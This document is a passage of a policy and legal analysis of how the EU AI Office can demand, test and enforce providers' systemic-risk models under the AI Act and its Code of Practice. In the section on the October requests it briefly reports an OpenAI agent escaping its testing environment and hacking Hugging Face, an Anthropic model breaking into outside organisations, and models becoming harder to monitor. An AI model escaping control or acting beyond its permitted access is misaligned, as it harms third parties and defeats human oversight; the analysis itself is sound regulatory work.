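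Older engineering techniques divide the problem in other ways. Fault trees, unlike event trees, work backward from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is used to find failures of control. Touzet and colleagues give the example of an automated filter that approves a disguised request for dangerous laboratory instructions while the human who could overrule it acts too late. Every component may have worked as designed, so a list of failed components would not reveal the problem. STPA seems better suited to loss of control than to ransomware, which is one reason to doubt that a single method will ever suit all systemic risks.

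### What researchers agree on

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) addresses the question that Measure 3.3 leaves open. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, it concludes that there is "no consensus" on what the state of the art is, or on which type of model suits which AI risk. This conclusion is fairly convincing because the paper's authors include people behind all three approaches described above, who had reason to favour their own methods. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also calls the field "nascent".

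The experts agreed much more about what a risk model should contain. According to the workshop paper, there is a general consensus that, for many questions, a model should set out the causal steps from hazard to harm. Participants also stressed that risk models rest on many assumptions, for example about how often attackers try and how well defences work. They favoured recording the assumptions, evidence and level of confidence behind each figure, so that someone can check which assumptions new information has overturned. One of the paper's recommendations is to encourage "structured disclosure of model assumptions and evidence".

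The banded approach requires analysts to document their assumptions, SaferAI cites clear assumptions as a reason for using its type of model, and the Berkeley paper calls for uncertainty to be explicit. Together, these sources give the AI Office much of the evidence it would need to argue that a risk model with hidden assumptions falls below the state of the art, whichever method the provider used.

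A provider could object that these sources are not independent. The people who wrote the workshop paper work at think tanks, universities and nonprofits, except for one independent researcher, and none lists an AI developer as an employer. Several had already written papers together. The objection doesn't defeat the argument, because the state of the art doesn't depend on providers' acceptance, but 22 people are a small basis for a legal standard. The conclusions of a larger meeting that included providers' risk modellers would carry more weight in court.

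There is less agreement on sensitivity analysis. Participants considered it a promising way to check a model when there are no real outcomes to compare it with. But the paper doesn't prescribe a particular test, and it warns that conclusions may change considerably within plausible ranges.

Varying one figure at a time can also miss errors in the way the figures combine. The workshop paper notes that most current models treat their figures as independent, although an AI model that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at others. Suppose an attack has two steps, and nobody knows whether a new AI model is strong or weak at hacking. If it is strong, each step succeeds with a probability of 0.19, and if it is weak, 0.01. With both cases equally likely, each step succeeds 10 percent of the time on average, and multiplying the averages gives 1 percent for the whole attack. The correct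 answer is 1.81 percent, because the strong model is good at both steps:

(0.19 × 0.19 + 0.01 × 0.01) / 2 = 0.0181

A provider that multiplied the averages would underestimate the risk by almost half, even though both figures were right. It is therefore worth asking providers how their risk models connect the steps, which they can explain in a sentence or two. Modelling every connection is harder, because five figures form ten pairs and ten figures form 45, and an analyst rarely has data on every pair.

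For the same reason, the experts were sceptical of complicated models. When the data are poor, extra detail can create a false sense of accuracy. A provider with a short, simple risk model can cite this view. The AI Office would be wrong to assume that the forefront of research means the most elaborate technique.

The experts also expected the field to need several models for different questions, and saw comparing them as a strength. Two models may give different expected losses but still rank two safeguards in the same order. If the rankings differ too, comparing the models shows which assumption the ranking depends on. An order from the AI Office to use one method would remove this check.

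A risk model that covers only selected scenarios may be closer to a minimum estimate than to a full one. SaferAI's nine scenarios leave out many possible attacks, as any manageable set would. A total of EUR 15 million from one hospital scenario therefore doesn't show that cyber risk as a whole is below EUR 30 million. According to the workshop paper, such estimates are useful for comparing safeguards but less suitable for showing that an AI model is safe. Providers want to use them to show safety when they justify a release.

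The basic weakness of all these methods is that nobody has been able to check them against the disasters they are supposed to predict. An insurer can compare its flood model with decades of flood records, but no such records exist for catastrophic AI misuse. The workshop paper suggests checking parts of a risk model instead, for instance by comparing an estimate with the results of a trial in which novice hackers use an AI model.

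### A choice that can change the rating

Even a plain test score depends on choices that a reader may never see. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents the Systemic Risk Index, which rates 18 AI models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. The index groups the items under the four risks that the Code always covers. It measures how models behave in tests but doesn't trace how harm would follow, so it isn't a risk model in the Code's sense, though its scores are the kind of evidence that goes into one.

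The researchers put each item to the models in several forms. They reworded it, changed its tone or framing, asked the model to reconsider, and placed it in a realistic work setting with invented documents. A higher score means safer behaviour. The scores can be combined by averaging across all the forms or by averaging only the model's worst score on each item.

Scoring the 18 models by their worst response instead of their average lowered their scores by between 14 and 37 points out of 100. The index has 15 grades from F- to A+, so even the smallest fall is about two grades. Some fall is unavoidable, because a model's worst response can't be better than its average, but the switch also changes which models look safest.

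| Model | Average | Worst case | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.85 | 73.09 | 14.76 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.35 | 50.28 | 22.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.42 | 35.83 | 36.59 |

Gemma and Llama look equally safe on average, but Llama scores 14 points lower in the worst case. Which comparison is better depends on how persistent the attackers are. The average is a reasonable guide to the risk from someone who asks once, in whatever words come to mind, while the worst case is closer to the risk from an attacker who keeps rephrasing a request until the model helps. A provider that uses an average refusal rate to model deliberate misuse therefore assumes, perhaps without noticing, that attackers will not keep trying.

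The index also offers a choice of how much a model's general capability should count against it. A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60 scores 80 if capability has no weight. If capability has half the weight, the formula gives the square root of 80 × (100 − 60), or about 57.

Emmerson and colleagues disclose both choices and let users change them. If a provider reported only the final score, the AI Office could not tell how much of it came from the tests and how much from the method of combining them. The Office can ask about this without prescribing either method.

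The size of the falls is less certain than the precise figures imply, because some of the lower scores may come from a changed question. A reviewer compared 96 of the altered requests with the originals and judged that 83 percent still tested the same harm, but only 67 percent of those on manipulation did. Disclosure also doesn't guarantee that users understand the score. In a survey of 21 users, 20 said they understood what the score meant, but only ten said they understood what it does not represent.

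### What providers have published

Providers' published Frameworks mostly set capability levels, and a provider adds safeguards if tests show that its model has reached one. Murray and colleagues object that this measures a source of risk and not the risk itself. Reaching a level doesn't show how many people would misuse the model, how much damage they would do, or whether the added safeguards are enough.

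The Berkeley paper by Jackson and colleagues collects the cyber thresholds that the main developers had published by January 2026. The table below compares the wording of six of them. A threshold is only part of a Framework, so a company may have done work that its threshold doesn't mention.

| Provider and document | Does the threshold set out a pathway? | Assumptions it states | Modelling method or sensitivity test |
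|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework v2 | In part: automating an attack from start to finish | Targets are reasonably well defended | None |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy v2.2 | In part: examples of attacks, such as complex malware | None | None |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework v3.0 | No | None | None |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework | In part: from finding a weakness to exploiting it | The attacker is moderately skilled | None |
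| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | In part: examples of attacks, including on critical infrastructure | The attacker's level of skill | None |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Yes: from entering a network to stealing data or demanding a ransom | The target is fully patched; the attack costs much less than on the black market | None |

Meta's threshold comes closest to a risk model. It starts from an outcome, describes a threat scenario that leads to it, and lists the capabilities an AI model would need. Meta is the only one of the six that has not signed the Code. A signatory that says it cannot publish such a pathway would have to explain why Meta could.

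Google's threshold describes no pathway, but it refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is a probability multiplied by a loss, so applying this threshold seems to require some kind of estimate. The AI Office could ask how Google makes it. None of the six thresholds gives a figure for the probability or size of the harm. Magic, a smaller developer, does use numbers. One of its criteria is that the model reduces an expert attacker's cost of finding new software vulnerabilities or breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold. That is precise enough to test, but it doesn't show how much harm would follow.

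xAI had no cyber threshold at the time and relied on its model refusing harmful requests, although it had thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Mistral AI, another signatory, is absent from these tables. It is also absent from the comparison in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which sets the Code's rules on risk governance beside the frameworks of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Mistral's two models had the lowest worst-case scores of the 18 in the Systemic Risk Index. This says nothing about how well the company models its risks, but if either model is in the systemic-risk class, the AI Office has a good reason to read its Model Report closely.

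The OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta documents in the table were published between April and September 2025, before the Commission could enforce the duties, and companies revise these texts often. Anthropic had by then also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out risk tiers for cyber offence. Jackson and colleagues' workshop paper still found in September 2026 that current practice consisted of capability tests, qualitative arguments for safety and scattered quantitative studies. Providers run trials that measure how much an AI model helps people, and these could supply some of the figures in a risk model. The connection between those trials and an estimate of harm seems to be missing from public material.

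The AI Office sees more than the public does, because it receives the full Model Reports. Measure 10.2 of the Code requires signatories to publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A summary may leave out sensitive details. Participants in the workshop similarly wanted to share general findings widely but keep detailed scenarios and figures for trusted technical bodies, because a full attack pathway could help an attacker.

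Public documents are therefore weak evidence of what providers do internally. If most Model Reports listed every main assumption, listing them could already be best practice, and only the Office would know. But the reports may contain as little detail as the published thresholds, in which case the Office has to rely on research when it asks for more.

### Why biological risk assessments are hard to compare

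For biological risk, for example, each provider chooses its own approach. In October 2026, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that the resulting evaluations are difficult to compare across providers because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

The choice of baseline alone can make the same result look alarming or reassuring. Suppose that 5 percent of novices complete a laboratory task with only a textbook, 10 percent with an internet search, and 20 percent with an AI model (the figures are invented). A provider that compares its model with the textbook would report a fourfold increase in the success rate, while one that uses the internet search as its baseline would report a twofold increase. Both would be correct, but a reader who saw only "fourfold" and "twofold" would conclude that the first provider's model is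 more dangerous.

GovAI identifies two other problems. First, evaluations have concentrated on the standard public version of a model and have less consistently covered other arrangements, such as trusted access programmes, which give selected users special access. Such access may change the risk considerably, for instance if the safeguards are weaker. In a risk model, it would be a separate pathway with its own probability of getting past the safeguards. Second, outsiders can see little of how providers monitor and respond to new findings about biological risk, before and after release.

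The report makes nine recommendations, and five of them have priority. Providers should:

- evaluate the risks of trusted access;
- set up processes for monitoring, escalation and incident reporting after release;
- report how well their safeguards work and how robust they are against misuse;
- link each capability threshold to a named response;
- report in a standard format how much their models help people with biological tasks.

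The last of these would make providers' results easiest to compare. A standard format could require every provider to state its baseline, the participants' skills and the version of the model tested. The AI Office could then see that the two providers above had obtained the same result, without having to tell either of them how to run the trial or which type of risk model to use.

GovAI acknowledges that some of its recommendations would require the AI Office to issue guidance or revise the Code. GovAI also belongs to the consortium building risk models of these threats for the Office, so the Office is likely to consider its proposals. But a common format for biological risk would not transfer easily to harmful manipulation, where it is much less clear what would count as a successful "task".

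### What each demand can rest on

| Demand | Support from research | Support from published practice |
|---|---|---|
| A narrative | Strong if it sets out the causal steps; weak for a bare narrative | Partial: Meta describes a full pathway, most others only fragments |
| Explicit assumptions | Strong, across different methods | Weak: mostly the attacker's skill or the target's defences |
| A sensitivity analysis | Moderate: researchers use and recommend it, but have no agreed form | None in the published cyber thresholds |
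| A named method | None | None |

Research therefore supports more than providers have shown in public, as one would expect if the state of the art goes beyond best practice. The AI Office has good grounds to ask a signatory for the steps from the model to the harm and the assumptions behind them. For the steps, Touzet and colleagues say that a well-formed scenario includes the initial hazard, the conditions that have to hold, the events in causal order, the barriers that might stop them and the final harm.

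Research gives less support to a demand for numerical estimates. SaferAI argues strongly for them, partly because claims that use words like "significantly" are so hard to prove wrong. But Touzet and colleagues accept that qualitative estimates suit some risks better, and they warn against trusting a number just because it looks precise. A provider could combine a well-documented pathway with qualitative estimates and still claim, with some justification, that its method is serious.

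The Office should ask providers for the result of a sensitivity analysis and let them choose the technique. Shapley values or a Monte Carlo simulation might help a provider, but nothing in the research suggests that every provider has to use them.

The Office could also record these points of agreement. The Future Society proposes that the Office maintain a register of state-of-the-art measures, with advice from the scientific panel, and share sensitive details only with a restricted group. An entry for Measure 3.3 could require a list of assumptions with the evidence for each, without mentioning event trees or Bayesian networks.

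If researchers settle on a named method, they will probably do so first for cyber offence. MITRE ATT&CK already gives analysts a shared vocabulary for the steps of an attack, so two providers could at least break down the same scenario in the same way. The workshop paper found no equivalent for harmful manipulation, loss of control, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

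## What information the AI Office can demand about a risk model

The research gives the AI Office good reasons to ask for a provider's assumptions and some test of them, but the Office also needs the legal power to do so. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it request information, and Article 92 lets it evaluate the AI model itself.

### What arrives unasked and what the Office has to request

Signatories send the Office two unredacted documents without waiting for a request. The Framework is due within five business days of the signatory confirming it, and the Model Report by the time the model is released. All providers of models with systemic risk, including those that haven't signed the Code, must also report serious incidents. For example, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed in September 2026 that OpenAI had filed a report after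 its AI agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Reviewers can use incident reports to check a risk model, starting with any incident pathway that the provider had left out or called unlikely.

Other material stays with the provider until the Office asks for it. Signatories must keep this material, including their reasons for choosing a method, for at least ten years after release. The Act requires technical documentation from every provider. For models with systemic risk, this covers how the provider evaluated the model and what it found, but the Act doesn't list risk modelling among the required contents. A non-signatory such as Meta could therefore have complete technical documentation that contains nothing about how its model might lead to harm.

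Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that the Act requires and any "additional information" it needs to assess whether the provider complies. For example, it can request the spreadsheet behind an estimate of EUR 15 million a year, even if the Model Report contains only the result. The Commission can also request information that the scientific panel needs for its own tasks, if the panel substantiates its request.

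In every request, the AI Office must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A court can annul a vague request. In *HeidelbergCement* (2016), a competition case, the CJEU annulled a long questionnaire to a German cement maker because the Commission had explained its suspicions too vaguely. The Commission had begun its inspections more than two years earlier, so the court expected it to be more precise. When the AI Office asks a signatory about its risk modelling, it will already have a Model Report, so it should likewise be able to name the risk, the estimate and the step it doubts.

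The Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The Act doesn't prescribe a format, so this could consist of meetings, written questions or both. A dialogue suits risk modelling because the provider can agree to produce an analysis that doesn't exist yet, but it can also decline.

According to the Commission's guidelines, non-signatories may receive a larger number of formal requests and have to give more detail (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). This makes sense for risk modelling, where the Office starts with less information about these providers.

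### Is a "simple request" voluntary?

EU competition law gives the Commission two kinds of information request. A company may ignore a simple request, but it risks a fine if its answer is misleading. It must answer a request made by formal decision. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, copies this distinction.

Article 91 of the AI Act provides for only one kind of request, and the provider "shall supply" the information. Yet Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information". Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a two-step practice. If a company does not answer the first request, the Commission can send a second, and the company then risks a fine for not replying.

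The Office seems to have borrowed the gentler first step, a "simple" request, from competition law. The Act's wording already obliges a provider to answer that request, so relying on the title to ignore it would be unwise. But if the Commission tried to fine a provider for not answering, the provider could argue that the title had misled it. A second, clearly binding request would avoid that dispute but add a few weeks.

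The position is clearer on access to a model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines, refers to a "decision requesting access". It also confirms that the Commission can use its powers before opening formal proceedings, so the Office can ask about a provider's risk model without first accusing the provider of anything.

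### One round of requests in August, another in the autumn

The Office sent its first requests on Monday, 24 August 2026. Some reports give 29 August, but Euractiv had already reported the requests on the 26th. The confusion probably arose because Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests publicly on the weekend of the 29th. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) mentions a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen that weekend. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) gives the 29th as the sending date in its summary but as the date of her confirmation in the article itself.

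The information requests in August were a single round with two strands. According to Cornelißen, a Commission spokesman said the first concerned safety and security and the second concerned copyright and transparency. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests. Most of them were probably asked only about copyright and transparency. Euractiv gives the figure of more than 30 for the copyright questions and says that "certain" developers of the most advanced models received the safety questions. Mätzler similarly reports that only providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions on Article 55.

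The Commission did not publish a list of recipients. Huxiu names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers had received nothing because the Office was already in close dialogue with them. The Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic at the time, so those two may well have received nothing.

The Commission has not mentioned risk modelling in what it has disclosed about the August questions. Virkkunen listed four subjects: how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Answers on the first and last could supply inputs for a risk model, such as the chance that an AI model is stolen or the number of attempts at misuse. The questions on Article 55 may have gone further, but the questionnaires are not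 public.

In October the Commission sent a second, narrower round of requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control, the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). An OpenAI agent had escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had broken into three outside organisations. The formal requests came after both companies had voluntarily handed over documents that the Office reportedly found insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

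The scientific panel contributed questions to these requests (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). Besides answering the question about changes to their risk assessment, the companies had to list every instance in which a model had broken out. By late November, the Commission also wanted to know about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk. It was still assessing the replies in early December, when press reports suggested that it might open formal proceedings that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

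The two companies could object that the incidents happened during testing, and that the Act exempts research before a model goes on the market. If the duty to assess risks didn't apply, information about the assessment would hardly be necessary to judge compliance. According to Stanciuc, legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers these incidents at all. But the objection is stronger against a fine than against a request for information, because the Office needs facts about the tests, and about which models were already on sale, to decide whether the exemption applies.

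### Can the Office demand an analysis that nobody has run?

EU courts have not yet ruled on Article 91, so the best guide is competition law, where they have reviewed the Commission's information requests for decades.

The information must first be necessary. In *SEP* (1991), a Dutch electricity company refused to give the Commission its gas contract with the Norwegian supplier Statoil. The EU's lower court upheld the request, holding it was enough that the Commission could reasonably suppose the contract would help it establish whether the suspected infringement had taken place. It added that the burden on the company must be proportionate to the needs of the inquiry. Under this test, an AI provider could hardly refuse to name the source of the figures in its risk model.

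Courts also accept that a company may have to do some work to answer a request. In *Qualcomm v Commission* (2019), the Commission had requested detailed data while investigating whether the chipmaker had sold chips below cost. Qualcomm objected that it had to compile and process so much data that it was doing the Commission's job. The EU's lower court, the General Court, found the burden considerable but proportionate, and the CJEU dismissed Qualcomm's appeal in 2021.

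The AI Office's power to demand information has a limit, though its exact position is disputed. Advocate General Wahl took a stricter view in *HeidelbergCement*, objecting to the Commission making companies do work that was part of building its own case. The CJEU annulled the Commission's request for other reasons, so it didn't settle the point. The wording of other EU laws also matters. The chemicals regulation REACH expressly lets the EU's chemicals agency require a company to carry out a test the company has proposed, and Article 91 contains nothing similar.

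On the most plausible reading, Article 91 lets the Office require a provider to report, explain and process information the provider already has, but not to do new research. A sensitivity analysis can count as either processing existing information or new research.

In the hospital example, the provider already has a risk model with five figures, and recalculating the expected loss with the chance of building an attack at 0.2 instead of 0.1 takes a minute. A court that made Qualcomm process its sales data would probably let the Office require that calculation. The Office may not need to require it, because an official with the five figures can do the multiplication. For a more complicated risk model, such as a computer simulation, the Office can request the code and the input file and change the inputs itself.

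A provider with only a narrative, by contrast, has no figures to vary. To carry out a numerical sensitivity analysis, it would first have to build a risk model, perhaps by recruiting experts and asking each of them for dozens of estimates. Building that model would be new research, as would running a larger trial to find out whether the chance of building an attack is really 0.1.

The provider also has some protection against incriminating itself. *Orkem* (1989) concerned a French chemical company that the Commission had questioned about a suspected plastics cartel. The CJEU held that the company had to supply facts and documents, even if they helped prove an infringement. But the Commission could not force it to give answers that amounted to admitting one, and the court annulled questions that asked for details of a system for sharing out sales quotas. EU courts would very probably apply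 the same rule to Article 91, since the rule protects a company's right to defend itself.

| Question to the provider in the hospital example | Does it have to answer under Article 91? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Can you send us the spreadsheet behind the EUR 15 million? | Yes | It already exists |
| Where does the figure of 200 attempts come from? | Yes, even if the answer is "a guess" | The provider knows this |
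| What is the expected loss if the chance of building an attack is 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4? | Probably | It is a short calculation from figures the provider holds |
| Will you repeat the trial with 200 people? | No | It is new research |
| Do you accept that your method is below the state of the art? | No | It asks for an admission |

*Orkem* should not excuse a provider from answering a question such as "why did you consider this method adequate?", although this case is less clear. A provider might argue that any answer could help to convict it, but explaining a choice of method is part of showing compliance. Signatories have committed to giving the Office their reasons for choosing a method, and non-signatories have to demonstrate that their alternative means of compliance are adequate.

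### What the Office can do with "we have none"

Suppose the Office asks for every sensitivity analysis that informed the model's release, and the provider answers that it has none. This is a factual answer, so the provider has to give it even though it is embarrassing. If the provider later produces an analysis dated before the release, either the date or the answer is wrong, and a wrong answer can lead to a fine.

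The Office can then ask how the provider knew that the risk was acceptable. The provider might answer that it used deliberately pessimistic figures throughout, for instance by assuming that every attempt gets past the safeguards. With the other figures unchanged, that assumption gives an expected loss of EUR 50 million a year. The answer would be persuasive if the provider's limit were EUR 100 million, but a provider whose limit is EUR 30 million can't give it.

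If a signatory can't give a good reason for omitting a sensitivity analysis, the omission is evidence about the quality of its assessment. It doesn't prove an infringement, because no Measure requires a sensitivity analysis by name, but it makes the signatory's safety margin and its decision to release the model much harder to defend.

The Office can also check whether an answer of "none" is true by requesting internal documents, including emails. In *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* (2023), the General Court upheld a request for all the company's documents that contained certain search terms, with safeguards for sensitive personal data. Such documents might show that an AI company's staff ran pessimistic scenarios that never reached the Model Report. The Office's Whistleblower Tool, which the European Commission announced when enforcement began, gives people who work with providers a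 secure way to report violations, so an engineer could use it to tell the Office about those scenarios.

And if the information is insufficient to judge compliance, the Office may evaluate the model itself.

### What testing the model can settle

Article 92 allows the Office to conduct evaluations for two purposes. It can assess a provider's compliance, but only if the information it first requested under Article 91 was insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Before requesting access, the Commission can also start a second form of structured dialogue to gather information about the provider's internal testing, safeguards and procedures.

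Under Article 2 of the European Commission's regulation, access may include the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to change the system's state during a test. It may extend to everything the provider's own employees can use. The Commission must specify the technical means, conditions and deadline, and the access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. The provider may not impose technical limits that materially hinder the evaluation. If necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality, the Commission can require the provider to switch off logging, so that it can't study the tests and prepare its next model for them.

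For the hospital risk model, evaluators could attack the safeguards to check the 0.3 figure and run their own trial to check the 0.1 figure. If they had the weights, they could also study the pathway the provider left out, which involves a stolen copy of the model.

But this would test only two of the five figures. Of the other three, the number of attempts depends on criminals, the chance that an attack reaches its target depends largely on hospitals, and the cost depends on what happens to patients and services afterwards. Even if the evaluators confirmed both of the provider's figures exactly, 500 attempts a year instead of 200 would bring the expected loss to EUR 37.5 million, which exceeds the provider's limit. The provider would have passed the test with a risk model that supports the wrong decision.

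Conversely, if evaluators find that the model helps people build attacks twice as often as the provider thought, but hospitals block nearly all of them, the release may have been justified. An evaluation supplies evidence for a risk model, but someone still has to judge whether the pathways are complete and the figures are consistent. The Office can request the documents needed for that judgment under Article 91, so it should do so before it spends months on testing.

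### Who can judge a risk model

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit responsible for evaluations at 36 people in July. A month earlier, Virkkunen had said in a parliamentary reply that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (quoted in Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The difference may come from how staff were counted, and it matters little for the workload.

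As a rough estimate, suppose ten providers each submit two Model Reports a year, with one risk model for each of the four risks that the Code always covers. That makes 80 risk models a year. If ten members of the unit did nothing else, each person would have more than six weeks per risk model, which is enough to read the documents, question the provider and rerun the calculations. With 100 providers, each person would have about three working days per risk model, which is barely enough to find the assumptions. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph.

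The safety unit may be shorter of skills than of time. Most of its staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Virkkunen's reply. They should be good at judging whether 0.1 is a plausible probability of building an attack. Judging an estimate of hospital losses, or whether an expert panel was well run, requires other skills. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, can help with some of this. It supports the Commission and was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, as Cornelißen reports. It is better placed than an AI company to know how well European hospitals defend their networks.

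The Office also has a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, who supports its work on model testing and evaluation, according to the European Commission. His academic field, the mathematical verification of systems that behave partly at random, is unusually close to risk modelling. One adviser can set the questions for reviewers and look at the hardest cases, but he can't review 80 risk models a year.

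The scientific panel is the best source of specialist knowledge. It has 60 experts, and the European Commission lists risk assessment methodologies among their areas of expertise. Members include Anna Katariina Wisakanto, who was lead author on the proposal to use broad risk bands, and Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the drafting of the Code's safety and security chapter. They could tell the Office whether a provider had used a serious method competently. However, they work for the panel part-time at most, and in November it was still defining the scope of its first work.

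Its members also have their own views. Adam Gleave, for example, heads FAR.AI, which is helping to build risk models for the Office. This experience is valuable, but a provider with a different approach might suspect that a reviewer was comparing its risk model with the reviewer's own. The Office could reduce this suspicion by consulting at least two experts who favour different approaches and giving the provider their reasons.

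The independence rules for outside evaluators cover their ties to AI companies. Under Article 3 of the European Commission's regulation, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically exclude an expert, which is probably wise because many people with relevant experience gained it by testing models for the companies that built them. Experts must declare their interests and keep what they learn confidential. A provider can object to an appointment, but the Commission may end the appointment on that ground only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria.

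Under Article 4, the Commission can find these experts by publishing a call, keeping a standing list, appointing members of the scientific panel directly or using a public procurement procedure. A standing list would help most with risk modelling if it included people who don't work on AI. A specialist in hospital security or insurance losses may judge the last two figures in the example better than anyone who can test the AI model.

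## When a weak risk model can lead to an order or a fine

If the AI Office concludes that a signatory's risk modelling falls short of Measure 3.3 of the Code, the Commission can't fine the company for that alone, because the Code is not part of the AI Act. The Commission has to show that the provider infringed the Act by failing in its duty under Article 55(1)(b) to assess and mitigate systemic risks. To make the provider redo the risk model, the Commission also needs the power to order that, and it is doubtful whether it has that power.

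### What signing the Code is worth

The European Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. In its guidelines for providers, the European Commission (2025) promises that when it enforces the rules against companies that have signed the Code, it will focus on whether they follow it. It may also reduce their fines to recognise commitments they have implemented. A signatory that models its risks as Measure 3.3 requires is therefore fairly safe in practice, because the Commission would have to explain why following a Code it had judged adequate was not enough.

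The legal protection is weaker. When the legislators amended the Act in July 2026, they wrote in recital 41 that codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity (Council of the European Union, 2026). They also removed the Commission's power to approve a code and give it general validity, so the Commission can no longer use that power to extend Measure 3.3 to Meta.

The guidelines state that a provider that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit of the Code for that part. The same must be true of a signatory that ignores a single Measure, because a company can sign a code without adhering to it, and Article 55(2) requires providers that "do not adhere" to a code to have alternative adequate means of compliance.

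Signing could even increase such a company's fine, though the Commission will more likely just decline to reduce it. Article 101 requires the Commission to take into account commitments "made" in codes of practice when it sets a fine, but doesn't specify whether they lower or raise it. A provider that promised state-of-the-art risk modelling and delivered four sentences can hardly claim that it didn't know it had to do more. But if the Commission increased fines for broken promises, companies would have a reason not to sign.

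### What a provider outside the Code has to show

A non-signatory has to tell the AI Office what it does instead of following the Code and explain how this meets its obligations. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the provider compares its own measures with those in the Code. For cyber offence, the entry beside Measure 3.3 might be: "We test our models against a capability threshold but do not trace pathways." The provider then has to explain why the threshold is enough. It might argue that it set the threshold by assuming that every capable user would attack and succeed, which would be a crude risk model but one that a reviewer could check.

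The gap analysis is only a suggestion, but Article 55 itself requires non-signatories to demonstrate adequate means of compliance. A non-signatory that submits nothing therefore probably infringes the Act, even if its internal risk model is good. The Commission may find it easier to act against this company than against a signatory that submits a weak report.

If the non-signatory does submit an explanation, the Commission has to show that it is inadequate. EU courts require the Commission to prove the infringement in competition cases that can end in a fine, and they would very probably do the same here. Article 55(2) requires the provider to give its reasons but not to prove its innocence.

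### Can the Commission order a new risk model?

Article 93 allows the Commission to "request" measures from a provider. The word sounds mild, but a provider that doesn't carry out a requested measure risks a fine, so the request works like an order. The European Commission's *Article 93*, which gives the text as amended up to 27 July 2026, lists what the Commission may request:

- appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
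- mitigation measures, if an evaluation of the model has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk;
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The first item mentions Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which contains the duty to assess systemic risks. Article 53 covers technical documentation, copyright and the public summary of training content, and Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU. Read literally, Article 93 lets the Commission order a provider to complete its technical documentation but not to assess its systemic risks properly, even though that duty is more important.

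Article 53 obliges providers to cooperate with the Commission, but this duty supports the powers that the Commission already has. It would be circular for the Commission to derive a new power from it by claiming that redoing a risk model is a form of cooperation.

Article 54 is more promising because it refers to Article 55. The representative's mandate must include verifying that the provider has fulfilled its obligations under Articles 53 and 55. The Commission could therefore request that an American provider let its representative check the risk assessment. A representative that has reason to think the provider is breaching its obligations must give up the mandate and tell the AI Office why. This puts some pressure on the provider, but it is not an order to redo the risk model. It also wouldn't apply to a European company such as Mistral AI.

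### Was the omission a mistake?

The Commission's best argument is that the legislators meant to include Article 55. Under recital 164 of the Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), compliance with "the obligations" of these providers should be enforceable through, among other things, requests to take appropriate measures, with no exception for systemic risk. It would also be strange if the Commission could order a company to correct its copyright policy but not its assessment of a possible cyberattack on hospitals. Christoph likewise describes Article 93 as covering non-compliance in general.

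A drafting error is quite possible, since the legislators made a similar one elsewhere. Recital 41 of the 2026 amendments cites Article 54(2) as a basis for relying on codes of practice, but that paragraph concerns authorised representatives. The legislators evidently meant Article 55(2).

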